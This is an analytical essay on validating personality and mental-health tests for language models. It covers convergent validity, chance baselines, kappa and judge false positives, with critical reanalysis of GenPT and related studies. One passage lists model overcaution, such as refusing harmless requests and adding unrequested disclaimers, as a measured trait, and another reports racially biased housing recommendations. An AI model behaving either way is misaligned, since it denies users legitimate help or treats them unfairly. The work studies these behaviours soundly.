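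Low correlations between scores for different traits are reassuring only when correlations between scores for the same trait are high. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared profiles from two text-analysis tools, SEANCE and LangExtract. The two tools' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06, with none above 0.12. Scores for different traits were similarly unrelated, and the paper infers from this that neither tool systematically confuses one construct with another, but two sets of random scores would also be unrelated.

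### Questionnaires that do not predict behaviour

A trait should also show in what a model does outside the test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked this for three established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They gave the questionnaires five times each to 17 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

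The answers were moderately reliable. They changed little when the researchers rephrased the items or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, but reversing the order of the answer options made them much less consistent, especially for two of the smaller models. Rephrasing can also shift people's answers, so the researchers gave both wordings to 150 Americans and used the consistency of their answers as the standard.

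Jung and colleagues then tested three relations that theory predicts and that earlier studies had found in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, and higher scores for respect for authority went with higher scores for benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. Both correlations were moderate. Higher scores for concern for fairness went with lower hostile sexism scores, but only weakly. Jung and colleagues count these results as convergent validity.

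That is weaker support than it sounds. With 17 models, each counted once, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so a weak correlation could easily be due to chance, and even a moderate one might be. All the scores also come from rating-scale questionnaires, so a tendency to give socially approved answers, stronger in some models than in others, could produce all three correlations.

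The comparison with behaviour used a different task for each construct:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in American cities to pairs of users who differed only in race, choosing from 20 options per city. The researchers measured whether white users got the better-off areas.
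- For moral values, the models advised people on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld each value.

No questionnaire predicted the matching behaviour well. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that scored as least biased tended to behave worst. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

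A random-answer baseline would not have revealed this. A model that firmly rejects every racist statement on the questionnaire answers very differently from a random responder, and its score probably reflects accurately how it answers such statements. The error is reading the score as a measure of how it treats people. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. They also think open-ended questions might reflect behaviour better, though they did not test this.

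The housing task is an imperfect measure, as Cronbach and Meehl would have expected. A model can steer people towards wealthy parts of Chicago only if it can identify them, so larger models may show more bias partly because they are better at identifying them. This could explain some of the negative correlation for racism, but the questionnaire would still be a poor guide to what users will experience.

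### Six facets measured in three ways

In their persona study, Zhang and colleagues apply the multitrait-multimethod test to language models more fully. The traits are six narrow facets of personality: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. The methods are the questionnaire, the open prompts and the multiple-choice scenarios. Each scenario option had a preset score, so only the open answers needed a judge model.

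For the 75 well-known personas, the researchers combined five ways of describing a persona with four answering models and ran 360 tests. Scores for the same facet from different methods had an average correlation of 0.73. This correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of tests. It exceeded the correlations between different facets in 79% of tests when those facets were measured by different methods, and in 71% when they were measured by the same method. It met all three requirements in 68% of tests. For personas drawn from two collections of anonymous chats, 75% and 63% of tests met all three.

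The overall pass rate hides large differences between facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. For the well-known personas, creative imagination's same-facet correlations exceeded the different-facet correlations in only 33% of tests across methods and 18% of tests within a method. Yet its scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.67 for the scenarios and 0.52 for the open answers. Those correlations alone would make it look like a moderately good measure.

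The mismatched-pair comparison supports the same conclusion. A persona's scenario choices fitted its own questionnaire better than any other persona's in about 231 of 1,500 trials, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This was about 1.5 times as many as for the open answers. For the anonymous personas, the scenario choices identified the right questionnaire 8% to 9% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

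Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that neither test can show how much of the agreement is specific to the persona and how much is the style of the model that produced all three sets of answers. The invented matrix illustrates part of the difficulty. Suppose that expressiveness also accounts for 20% of the scenario scores, replacing half of the error. The two loneliness scores then correlate at 0.69 instead of 0.35, although neither reflects loneliness any more than before. The correlation between judged loneliness and scenario curiosity also rises, from zero to 0.35. The gap between the two correlations is unchanged, which is why Campbell and Fiske recommend judging validity by the gap when the methods are not fully independent. The figure of 0.73 should therefore not be read on its own.

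A style that raises or lowers all six facets together cannot explain the results, because the facets would not then separate. A habit that affects every persona equally cannot explain them either, because adding a constant does not change correlations across personas. The remaining explanation is the model's impression of each persona. Given a few lines in which someone snaps at a colleague, a model may infer that the person is volatile. That one guess may lead it to agree with "I am temperamental" on the questionnaire, choose the angriest option in a scenario and write about losing its temper at work. The facets would separate and the persona would match its own questionnaire, even if the person was usually calm.

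The study contains some evidence of this. It compared the questionnaire scores with personality ratings voted on by users of a public website. When the model was given only a persona's dialogue, or a summary of it, the questionnaire scores correlated with the votes at about 0.30. When it was given the dialogue itself, the scenario choices correlated with the same questionnaire scores at 0.68 for fictional characters and 0.81 for real people. The gap is wide, although the votes are noisy and cover only five broad traits, which lowers the first correlation.

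*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) reports a similar agreement between a personality questionnaire and scores from an analysis of trait words for simulated people. The paper interprets this only as internal consistency, because the same model produced both and the design can't support a stronger conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the questionnaire answers from a separate model, or from the human user where there is one. A separate model may not be independent enough, because language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Contreras let no judge model rate models from its own company, and still found that the models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. The difference was just significant (p = 0.042) in a single uncorrected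 test of 25 models, and Contreras calls it suggestive.

Agreement across methods may also depend on whether the prompt assigns a persona. Contreras gave models direct statements and scenario questions about the same tendencies, with no persona in the prompt. The 25 models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Results from personas are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a consistent profile of its own.

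### Whether human constructs apply to models at all

Researchers who use these tests assume that the construct makes sense for a language model and check only whether a score measures it. Some researchers doubt this assumption. Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 definition of a construct refers to an attribute of people, and psychologists have worked out what anxiety or agreeableness means by studying how people differ.

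Jung and colleagues raise a statistical doubt about using human questionnaires on models. Psychologists check a questionnaire by giving it to a varied sample of people and looking at which items rise and fall together. It is unclear what the equivalent sample would be for models. If each model is one individual, nobody has established which differences between models count as individual differences. If one model is a whole population, researchers have to create the individuals by prompting it with personas, and the results may depend on the personas they pick. Earlier studies that ran this kind of analysis on models' answers to personality tests found groupings of items that looked arbitrary and did not match the human ones. Jung and colleagues add that using these questionnaires can encourage people to think of models as human, and that a model with a benign score may still behave harmfully.

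*MindShift* takes the opposite view in its conclusion about the MMPI. As evidence, it cites the shifts after prompting and the internal consistency of the scales, which was comparable to the test's usual level. But internal consistency measures reliability, and the judged scores in the invented matrix were also highly reliable.

If human vocabulary were the main problem, traits designed for models should work better. Contreras tested this with 300 questionnaire items about things models do and people mostly don't, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Their answers formed five stable factors, none of which matched a Big Five trait, and all reliabilities were at least 0.93.

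The factors were still almost unrelated to behaviour. On average, a model's self-report correlated at 0.09 with how people rated its free text. Guardedness was the clearest failure, because people rated it more reliably than any other trait and its correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report scores put it slightly below average on guardedness, while human raters put it almost two standard deviations above. Only verbosity showed some agreement, at 0.40, and with so few models even that could be chance.

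Borrowed human constructs cannot fully explain results like those of Jung and colleagues, because self-report fails for constructs built for models too. The same study supports the main reply to the doubters, since people who read the models' answers saw fairly stable differences in how cautious the models were. Those differences are real features of the text, whether or not anything in a model resembles human caution.

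According to this reply, a trait score can usefully describe behaviour without any claim about a mind. Zhang and colleagues say that a persona with consistent scores behaves "as if" it had a coherent set of traits. Contreras wants claims about a model's caution or helpfulness to rest on rated samples of its behaviour. Despite their doubts, Jung and colleagues recommend behaviour-focused tests that keep the psychological theory behind the human questionnaires.

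The reply is reasonable, but it does not remove the need for construct validity. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl answered a similar proposal from psychologists who wanted to drop constructs and list what each test predicts. They objected that people use tests to make predictions about new situations, for which no list exists yet. A researcher who reports that a model recommends poorer neighbourhoods to Black users is describing what it did and needs no construct. But calling the model racist also implies predictions about how it would write references for these users or advise them on a loan, and those predictions need checking.

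## Do the scores exceed chance?

A trait score must first differ from its baseline by more than chance would produce, whatever theory the score is based on. The tests for this are simple, but a small sample or the wrong chance level can make random guesses look like real measurements.

### The size of the difference

In an invented example, a judge model scores 40 of a chatbot's answers for loneliness, and they average 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The researcher has matched each answer with a passage of the same length on a similar subject, and these passages average 4.9. The main result is the difference of 1.2 points.

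The researcher subtracts each passage's score from the score of its matching answer to see how far chance could have moved that difference. Suppose the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 2.4. Dividing this by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of 0.38, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.0. The interval excludes zero, so the answers probably do score higher than such passages. But the true difference could be less than half a point, which would be a poor basis for calling the chatbot lonely.

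The baseline of 4.9 is an estimate from only 40 passages, so the interval used to compare it with the chatbot's average has to account for scatter in both. Checking whether an interval around the chatbot's average alone includes 4.9 leaves out the baseline's scatter.

### Counting shuffles

That interval relies on a bell curve, which may fit badly when there are few cases. A permutation test avoids the assumption by counting how often meaningless labels do as well as the real ones. If a researcher shuffles the labels *m* times, and *b* of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, then

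p = (b + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the real arrangement, which is as likely as any other if the labels mean nothing. If 12 of 9,999 shuffles equal or beat the real result, p is 13/10,000, or 0.0013. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.01, but leaving out the 1s would give p = 0 if no shuffle equaled or beat the real result.

When the scorer is a classifier trained on the labels, researchers must shuffle the labels before training and train a new classifier for each shuffle. Yauney and Mimno (2024) note in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that researchers have long done this, especially for small medical datasets.

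With very few cases, a researcher can list every possible arrangement. In a hypothetical mismatched-pair test, a chatbot plays four personas, each of which answers some open questions and a questionnaire. The researcher rates from 0 to 10 how well each set of open answers agrees with each questionnaire.

| Open answers by | Librarian's questionnaire | Sailor's | Teacher's | Chef's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
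| Librarian | **8** | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Sailor | 4 | **7** | 3 | 5 |
| Teacher | 7 | 2 | **6** | 4 |
| Chef | 3 | 5 | 4 | **6** |

The correct pairs, in bold, add up to 27. The four questionnaires can be assigned to the four sets of answers in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the 24 totals average 18.75. The second-highest total is 26, from swapping the librarian's and teacher's questionnaires. The correct assignment has the highest total of the 24, so p is 1/24, or 0.042.

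The p-value here is 1/24, or about 0.042, the smallest possible with four personas. If the teacher's answers had agreed with the librarian's questionnaire at 9 instead of 7, the swap would have totalled 28 and the p-value would have doubled to 0.083, above the usual 5% limit. With three personas, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so the result could not be significant at 5% however good the scorer was. With five personas, the smallest possible p-value is 1/120.

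Only nine of the 24 assignments give every persona another persona's questionnaire. The baseline average should come from those nine. The p-value requires all 24, because if the answers held no information about the personas, each assignment would be equally likely to score highest.

### What a guesser would get right

Some studies check their scores against known labels, such as a persona's level of depression. The usual chance level is then the accuracy of picking labels uniformly at random. With four labels that is 25%, and Yauney and Mimno prove that it stays the same however unevenly the labels occur.

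Giving every case the most common label often scores higher than guessing at random. This majority-class score depends entirely on how common that label is, so readers can calculate it only if the study reports the label frequencies.

For example, several studies of language models take their labels from *D4*, a Chinese dataset about depression. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022) collected descriptions of symptoms from 478 people, then had workers act out 1,339 conversations between doctors and patients based on those descriptions. Psychiatrists rated depression as absent in 430 conversations, mild in 342, moderate in 368 and severe in 199. Always answering "absent" would be right 32% of the time.

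For suicide risk, Yao and colleagues give frequencies only for the portraits. Of the 478, 338 had no risk, so always answering "none" would be right 71% of the time. The share in the conversations may differ, but Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, report that level 0 dominates the dataset for both depression and suicide risk. (For depression, "dominates" is a strong word for 32%.)

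A system can improve and still do worse than either guesser. In *Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation*, Lan, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both the psychiatrist and patients from this dataset. When the psychiatrist could draw on records of earlier cases, its accuracy on new patients rose from 16.4% to 23.2% for depression and from 12.0% to 13.6% for suicide risk. These are gains, as the paper says, but all four figures are below 25%. When the system read the original conversations instead, its accuracy for depression reached 32.4%, about the same as always answering "none". GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same comparison applies to any newer model.

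With 132 test patients, an accuracy of 12% is too far below the 25% expected by chance to be bad luck, so the system was probably making a consistent error. Lan and colleagues found that the simulated patients exaggerated. One patient had originally mentioned occasional urges to self-harm, which friends stopped in time, but the simulated version self-harmed about once a month. Overrating everyone's risk would push accuracy below chance if most people have no risk.

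### Agreement beyond chance

Two scorers who both favour one label will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each judge uses each label. Suppose two judges each label 12 of 15 personas "not lonely" and three "lonely", and they agree on 11 of the 15, or 73%. Two judges who used the labels this often but ignored the text would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

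On an ordered scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights and four levels, labels one level apart count as two-thirds of an agreement and labels two levels apart as one-third.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be useful whenever one model's labels serve as the standard for another. Yuan and colleagues report accuracy as high as 0.88 for Google's Gemini, but GPT-4o-mini produced the reference diagnoses from human notes on the patients' symptoms. If both models assign the same single diagnosis to most patients, some of that 0.88 is agreement by chance.

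### The best of several guessers

A researcher who tries several judges or prompts and reports the best result should compare it with the best of several guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* cases right, then

P(best of t guessers gets at least k right) = 1 − F(k − 1)^t

Yauney and Mimno calculate a stricter chance level, the average score of the best of several random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average that much, so the correction matters most for studies with few questions.

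To test how much this correction matters in practice, they ran six small language models on 16 tasks. For each combination, they tried up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt and kept the best accuracy. This beat uniform guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the best accuracy expected from as many random guessers as there were sets of examples. When they applied the correction to three sets of published results, between 3% and 10% of the apparent successes disappeared.

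The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, but Yauney and Mimno acknowledge that real classifiers are not. Two prompts that differ by a few words tend to make the same mistakes, so 200 similar prompts have fewer separate chances of a lucky result than 200 independent guessers, and the correction is too strict for them.

### Repeated answers are not new cases

A language model can quickly produce a thousand answers, which makes it easy to overstate the sample size. In the earlier example, eight lonely or sociable characters gave ten answers each. Answers from the same character resemble each other whether or not loneliness affects them, so the sample size is eight characters rather than 80 answers.

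There are only 70 ways to label four of eight characters as lonely, so shuffling the labels among characters cannot give a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014. Shuffling the 80 answers separately can give a p-value thousands of times smaller, but only because it treats the ten answers from each character as independent evidence.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

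Here *N* is the total number of answers, *k* is the number from each model or character, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model or character. With ten models, 100 answers from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. A million answers from the same ten models would still be equivalent to about 20.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Dzega and colleagues collected 945 picture stories from 15 models, so a test of whether newer and larger models score higher has at most 15 cases. For a claim about a single model, each question is a case. Asking one question 100 times gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that question, but little evidence of how it would answer others.

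### How GenPT works

The tests in GenPT suit these checks because the published tables contain enough detail to recover most of the counts. Wang and colleagues designed the three-stage assessment for personas that a language model plays, so the results describe the personas and not the underlying model.

1. The persona completes the tests. It writes stories about eight pictures, describes ten inkblots in order and finishes 20 sentences.
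2. A second model, the interpreter, turns the answers into scores and explains them.
3. A third step, the diagnostician, uses the scores and explanations to choose a level for each trait or risk.

Image generators produced the pictures and inkblots, and psychologists and artists reviewed them. The final pool had 28 pictures, 13 inkblots and 97 sentence openings. Wang and colleagues had earlier shown Gemini an original Thematic Apperception Test card. Gemini identified the test, gave a card number and listed common interpretations, which they took as strong evidence that the card was in its training data. The new inkblots are less novel, since they follow the design of the ten originals and some of the image prompts specified shapes suggesting a bat or a mask.

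The interpreter rates each story on the same eight scales that Dzega and colleagues used. If a story contains no evidence for a scale, the instructions are to give a 4, the middle of the range. This is a sensible way to handle a null response, and it would be easy to test with a few irrelevant stories. But the instructions also say to avoid giving the same score twice in a row unless the evidence is identical, which could push the scores for irrelevant stories away from 4.

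For the inkblots, the interpreter counts 22 features and combines them into four scores. The score for clear thinking, for example, adds two points for each common answer and one for each answer that fits the blot well. It subtracts three points for each answer that distorts the shape, and fewer for unusual answers and illogical remarks. Because the scores are sums of counts, they can vary with the length of the record, as they do in the older Rorschach systems.

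Wang and colleagues used 15 personas for each task. The personality tasks were to recover an anime character's level on each Big Five trait, from 1 to 5, and its Myers-Briggs type (MBTI), which consists of four two-way choices such as introvert or extrovert. Users of a public website had recorded the characters' traits. The mental health tasks were to recover a persona's levels of depression and suicide risk, each from 0 to 3. The researchers drew these personas at random from 1,338 profiles built from the Chinese depression dataset.

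Three small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Intern-S1-mini, took turns as interpreter and diagnostician. All three scored the same answers. The personas also filled in standard questionnaires for comparison.

### Accuracy against chance

The table shows the published accuracies as counts. Wang and colleagues report no chance levels, so the bottom row and the probabilities that follow are new calculations from their figures.

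| Method | Big Five levels right, of 75 | MBTI errors per character, of 4 | Depression right, of 15 | Suicide risk right, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 28 (0.37) | 0.73 | 2 (0.13) | 3 (0.20) |
| GenPT with Qwen3 | 25 (0.33) | 1.20 | 3 (0.20) | 6 (0.40) |
| GenPT with Phi-4 | 18 (0.24) | 2.20 | 6 (0.40) | 4 (0.27) |
| GenPT with Intern-S1 | 22 (0.29) | 1.67 | 6 (0.40) | 1 (0.07) |
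| Uniform guessing | 15 (0.20) | 2.00 | 3.75 (0.25) | 3.75 (0.25) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are slightly better for personality and that GenPT is better for mental-health risks.

Some of the personality results exceed chance. Random guessing would make 30 errors on average across the 15 characters' 60 MBTI choices. GenPT made 18 with Qwen3, and random guessing does that well about once in 750 tries. It made 25 with Intern-S1, which random guessing matches or beats 12% of the time, and 33 with Phi-4, slightly worse than chance. On the Big Five, uniform random guessing would match or beat Qwen3's 25 correct levels with probability 0.005, Intern-S1's 22 with probability 0.03 and Phi-4's 18 with probability 0.23. These probabilities treat each character's ratings as independent, which favors GenPT. Always guessing the most common MBTI type among anime characters might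 also beat random guessing.

The risk results are much weaker. GenPT's best accuracy is 0.40 (6 of 15), with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.68. A uniform guesser gets at least 6 of 15 right with probability 0.148. But 0.40 is the best of six results (three scoring models on two tasks), and at least one of six independent guessers would reach it with probability 0.62. The correct probability may be lower because the six results share personas and answers, but even the single-guesser probability of 0.148 would not be significant.

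Across all six results, GenPT got 26 of 90 right, compared with 22.5 expected from guessing, and independent guessers would do at least that well nearly a quarter of the time. The strongest evidence for GenPT is that three of the six results reach 6 of 15, which six independent guessers would manage only about 5% of the time. However, two of those three are for depression, from Phi-4 and Intern-S1 reading the same answers by the same 15 personas, so they may not be independent. If both models tended to answer "moderate" and six personas happened to be moderately depressed, both would get 6 of 15 without distinguishing between personas.

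Always guessing the most common class is a harder baseline to beat. In 15 personas drawn at random from the depression dataset, always answering "none" would get six or more right for depression about a third of the time. For suicide risk, if the profiles match the portraits and 71% have no risk, the same strategy would beat GenPT's 0.40 in about 99% of such samples. If only half have no risk, it would still beat it in about 70%. The paper and its appendix do not give the labels of the 15 personas, but the appendix says that they were selected with a fixed random seed, so someone with the code and the profiles should be able to recover the labels.

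The labels are at least partly predictable. Yao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same dataset, and the best identified the level of depression correctly 53% of the time from the conversations and 72% from written summaries. GenPT's task is harder. A worker acted out someone's symptoms, the researchers turned the conversation into a profile, and a model played the profile while writing about ambiguous pictures. Much of the information may be lost before the interpreter reads that writing.

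GenPT's advantage over the questionnaires is also uncertain. The questionnaires got 5 of 30 risk levels right, fewer than the 7.5 expected from guessing, so GenPT could do better than they did without beating chance. The largest gap, for depression, is four of 15 personas. Even in the most favourable case, where GenPT got right everything the questionnaire did and four more, a paired test gives a two-sided p of 0.125, so none of the gaps in the risk columns is statistically significant.

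Wang and colleagues argue that GenPT's advantage over the questionnaires does not depend on the scoring model, because it is larger than the spread among the three models. This does not hold in their suicide risk results, where the models range from 1 to 6 correct and the questionnaire got 3. Intern-S1 did worse than the questionnaire.

### Resistance to social desirability

The other claim for GenPT is that it resists pressure to look good, as supporters of projective tests would expect. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the assessments with a setting added to the prompt, either a job interview in which the persona should show its best self or a confidential counselling room in which it should answer honestly.

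They compared the results in each setting with the neutral ones in two ways. Weighted kappa measures whether the results stayed the same. The directional ratio covers only the results that changed, and is the share of them that moved in the more common direction:

directional ratio = max(number that rose, number that fell) ÷ number that changed

Each cell of the table gives kappa and then the directional ratio.

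| Task and setting | Questionnaire | GenPT with Qwen3 | GenPT with Phi-4 | GenPT with Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five, job interview | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| Big Five, counselling | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.56 |
| MBTI, job interview | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.28 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.55 |
| MBTI, counselling | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.20 / 0.52 |
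| Depression, job interview | 0.77 / 0.52 | −0.17 / 0.55 | −0.07 / 0.62 | −0.20 / 0.82 |
| Depression, counselling | 0.76 / 0.51 | −0.08 / 0.50 | −0.20 / 0.60 | −0.15 / 0.57 |
| Suicide risk, job interview | 0.67 / 0.71 | −0.11 / 0.56 | 0.01 / 0.50 | −0.42 / 0.55 |
| Suicide risk, counselling | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.05 / 0.60 | −0.07 / 0.60 | −0.05 / 0.78 |

The case for GenPT rests mainly on suicide risk. Most of the questionnaire answers stayed the same, but of those that changed, 71% moved towards lower risk in the job interview and 88% in the counselling room. Wang and colleagues call this a textbook sign of faking good, which they define as a clear shift in the healthy direction and a high kappa. None of GenPT's risk results has both features.

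The definition requires a high kappa, and none of GenPT's risk results has one, so none could have met it. A scorer that assigned risk levels at random would pass the same test. Wang and colleagues themselves interpret a low kappa with a low ratio as noise, and most of GenPT's risk results have both.

Wang and colleagues treat a directional ratio of 0.5 as the value for unsystematic change, but the formula always takes the larger group, so chance alone produces a higher average. If ten results change and both directions are equally likely, the ratio averages 0.62. With 100 changes, it averages 0.54. GenPT's 12 risk ratios average 0.60, which is about what chance would produce with so few personas.

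The kappas for GenPT's risk results range from −0.42 to 0.05, and ten of the 12 are below zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sample size, since each persona has only one risk label in each setting. With 15 labels chosen at random from four levels, kappa would have a standard error of about 0.19, which could account for most of the negative values. But a small sample makes kappa vary more around its true value and does not pull it down to zero, so if GenPT were as stable as the questionnaire, its kappas should scatter around 0.7.

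With 15 personas, a ratio of 0.55 is possible only if 11 labels changed and six of them moved the same way, and a ratio of 0.82 only if 11 changed and nine moved the same way. In at least three of the 12 comparisons, a sentence or two about the setting was followed by a different risk label for 11 of the 15 personas. The personality results are more stable, and Qwen3's kappas of 0.63 and 0.58 for the Big Five are well above chance.

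The questionnaire's kappas are not directly comparable, because they seem to come from individual items. Its ratio of 0.51 for depression requires at least 35 changes, and 15 risk labels could not produce that many. Pooling items also tends to raise kappa, since some items get low answers from nearly everyone in every setting. A fairer comparison would convert each questionnaire to a single risk level per persona, as Wang and colleagues did when they measured accuracy.

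The evidence that social desirability affects the questionnaire scores themselves is suggestive but incomplete. The paper does not report how many suicide items changed, and a ratio of 0.88 could come from as few as seven of eight. One persona changing its answers to several related items could produce most of the shift. The shift towards health was also, oddly, larger in the counselling room, where the instruction was to answer honestly. As Wang and colleagues say, this setting encourages people to disclose distress.

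### Whether GenPT responds to counselling

A useful measure of depression should change when a persona's circumstances do. Wang and colleagues therefore added a long conversation with a sympathetic psychologist before the assessment and expected the risk levels to fall. With Qwen3 as the scoring model, the average depression level moved by 0.80, compared with 0.08 for the questionnaire. It moved by 0.07 with Intern-S1 and did not move with Phi-4. For suicide risk, the shifts were 0.20 with Qwen3, 0.13 with Intern-S1, 0.07 with Phi-4 and 0.10 for the questionnaire.

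In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Wang and colleagues report that GenPT shifts by "roughly an order of magnitude more" than the questionnaire. They don't mention there that this was true for only one of the three scoring models, though they say in the paper itself that the response depends on the scoring model.

The shift of 0.80 is GenPT's most promising risk result. If Qwen3's labels before and after the conversation were both uniform guesses, the average change across 15 personas would have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so 0.80 is roughly two standard deviations from zero. Guessing would produce a shift that large about 5% of the time for any one model and task, and there were six such combinations.

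A larger sample could resolve most of this uncertainty. If GenPT's true accuracy were 0.40, a study would need about 70 personas to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from uniform guessing, and 1,338 profiles were available. Shuffling each model's predicted labels among the personas would also correct for any tendency to predict some levels more often than others.

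## Does the scorer respond to the trait or to fluent text?

A scorer can beat chance by responding to the trait or to something that usually comes with it, such as length, vocabulary or polish. A chatbot's answers combine all of these, so researchers have to test the scorer separately, on texts whose content they already know.

### A false-positive test

In a false-positive test, the researcher collects texts without the trait and scores them with the usual prompt and rubric. The test gives an average score and a false-positive rate, which is the share of these texts that the scorer still marks as having the trait:

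false-positive rate = trait-free texts marked as having the trait ÷ all trait-free texts

Researchers need the average score to say how lonely a chatbot is, and the rate of texts judged lonely to say whether it is lonely at all. Suppose the loneliness judge from the earlier example counts any score of 6 or more as lonely. The researcher gives it 50 texts of each of five kinds and gets these invented results.

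| Texts without a lonely writer | Average score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 1.1 | 0 of 50 |
| Gardening advice with its words scrambled | 1.6 | 0 of 50 |
| Gardening advice | 2.3 | 1 of 50 |
| First-person accounts of a busy family kitchen | 3.9 | 3 of 50 |
| Descriptions of deserted railway stations | 5.8 | 29 of 50 |

The overall rate for the 250 texts is 13%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the five kinds. The judge does well on random letters, but so would a scorer that only checked spelling. The last row is more useful because it shows that the judge often reads a description of an empty place as a sign that the writer is lonely.

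A judge with a true error rate of 6% would still score 50 texts without an error about 5% of the time, so 0 errors in 50 texts does not show that the error rate is zero.

The researcher also needs texts by plainly lonely writers, because a scorer that gives every text a 1 has no false positives. If the judge marks 90% of these texts as lonely, the likelihood ratio for a "lonely" verdict is 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45 against gardening advice, but only about 1.6 (0.90 ÷ 0.58) against the railway stations.

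### A judge that agreed with people and still saw absent traits

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports a false-positive rate for its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The judge scored answers on a 100-point scale between a trait's two poles, such as joyful and miserable, and was instructed to give 50 to an answer that clearly reflected neither. The assertiveness rubric described earlier had no score for an answer without the trait. The study counted a pole as present if the score was within about 30 points of it.

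Four people checked the judge by reading 100 answers covering ten pairs of traits and choosing one trait, the other, or "hard to say" for each answer. On average, two of them agreed on 76% of the answers and the judge agreed with them on 73%, so by that measure the judge was about as good as another person.

The judge found the pole that the model had been told to express 82% of the time when people also saw it, and 37% of the time when they did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.82 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.2, so a positive result from the judge raises a 50% probability that people would see the pole to only 69%.

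The study also reports that 79% of the answers the judge accepted did express the intended pole. This figure, called precision, depends on how common the trait is among the texts. The published rates imply that people saw the intended pole in about 63 of the 100 answers. If they had seen it in only 20, the same judge's precision would have been 36%.

The 37% combines answers that people found ambiguous with answers in which they saw the opposite pole. Of the answers the judge accepted, people found 15% (roughly ten) ambiguous and saw the opposite pole in 6%. The whole sample had only about 21 ambiguous answers, so the judge found the intended trait in about half of the texts most like a null response. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

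This result calls for caution for two reasons. A model had written every answer under instructions to express one pole of a trait, so the judge may have noticed faint traces that people missed. The study also used the judge only to sort answers into three groups, because its exact scores were unreliable. The researchers averaged many sorted answers to find patterns inside a language model, and stricter cut-offs hardly changed their main result. Someone who reports a single chatbot's trait score doesn't have these protections against the judge's errors.

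### Why agreement on ordinary answers is not enough

Most researchers validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings of ordinary answers. A judge can agree with excellent human raters on those answers and still give high scores to null responses. The human ratings can also be wrong, since people can see relations that are absent, as the Chapmans' students did.

A correlation does not measure the level of the scores, so it would not change if a judge added three points to every text's score. Dzega and colleagues also reported the average gap between the judges' scores and the human ones, which would reveal such an error, but only for the kinds of story they checked. Those stories came from scoring guidelines, so they presumably contained something to rate.

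The trait and the quality of the writing may also rise together in ordinary answers. Suppose human ratings of maturity correlate at 0.65 with how well written the stories are. A judge that measured only writing quality would then correlate with the human ratings at 0.65, about as highly as the judges that Dzega and colleagues chose. Nothing suggests that their judges worked this way, but the correlation cannot rule it out. Having the judges score well-written stories that have no bearing on the trait could do so.

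### Morbid images in Rorschach answers

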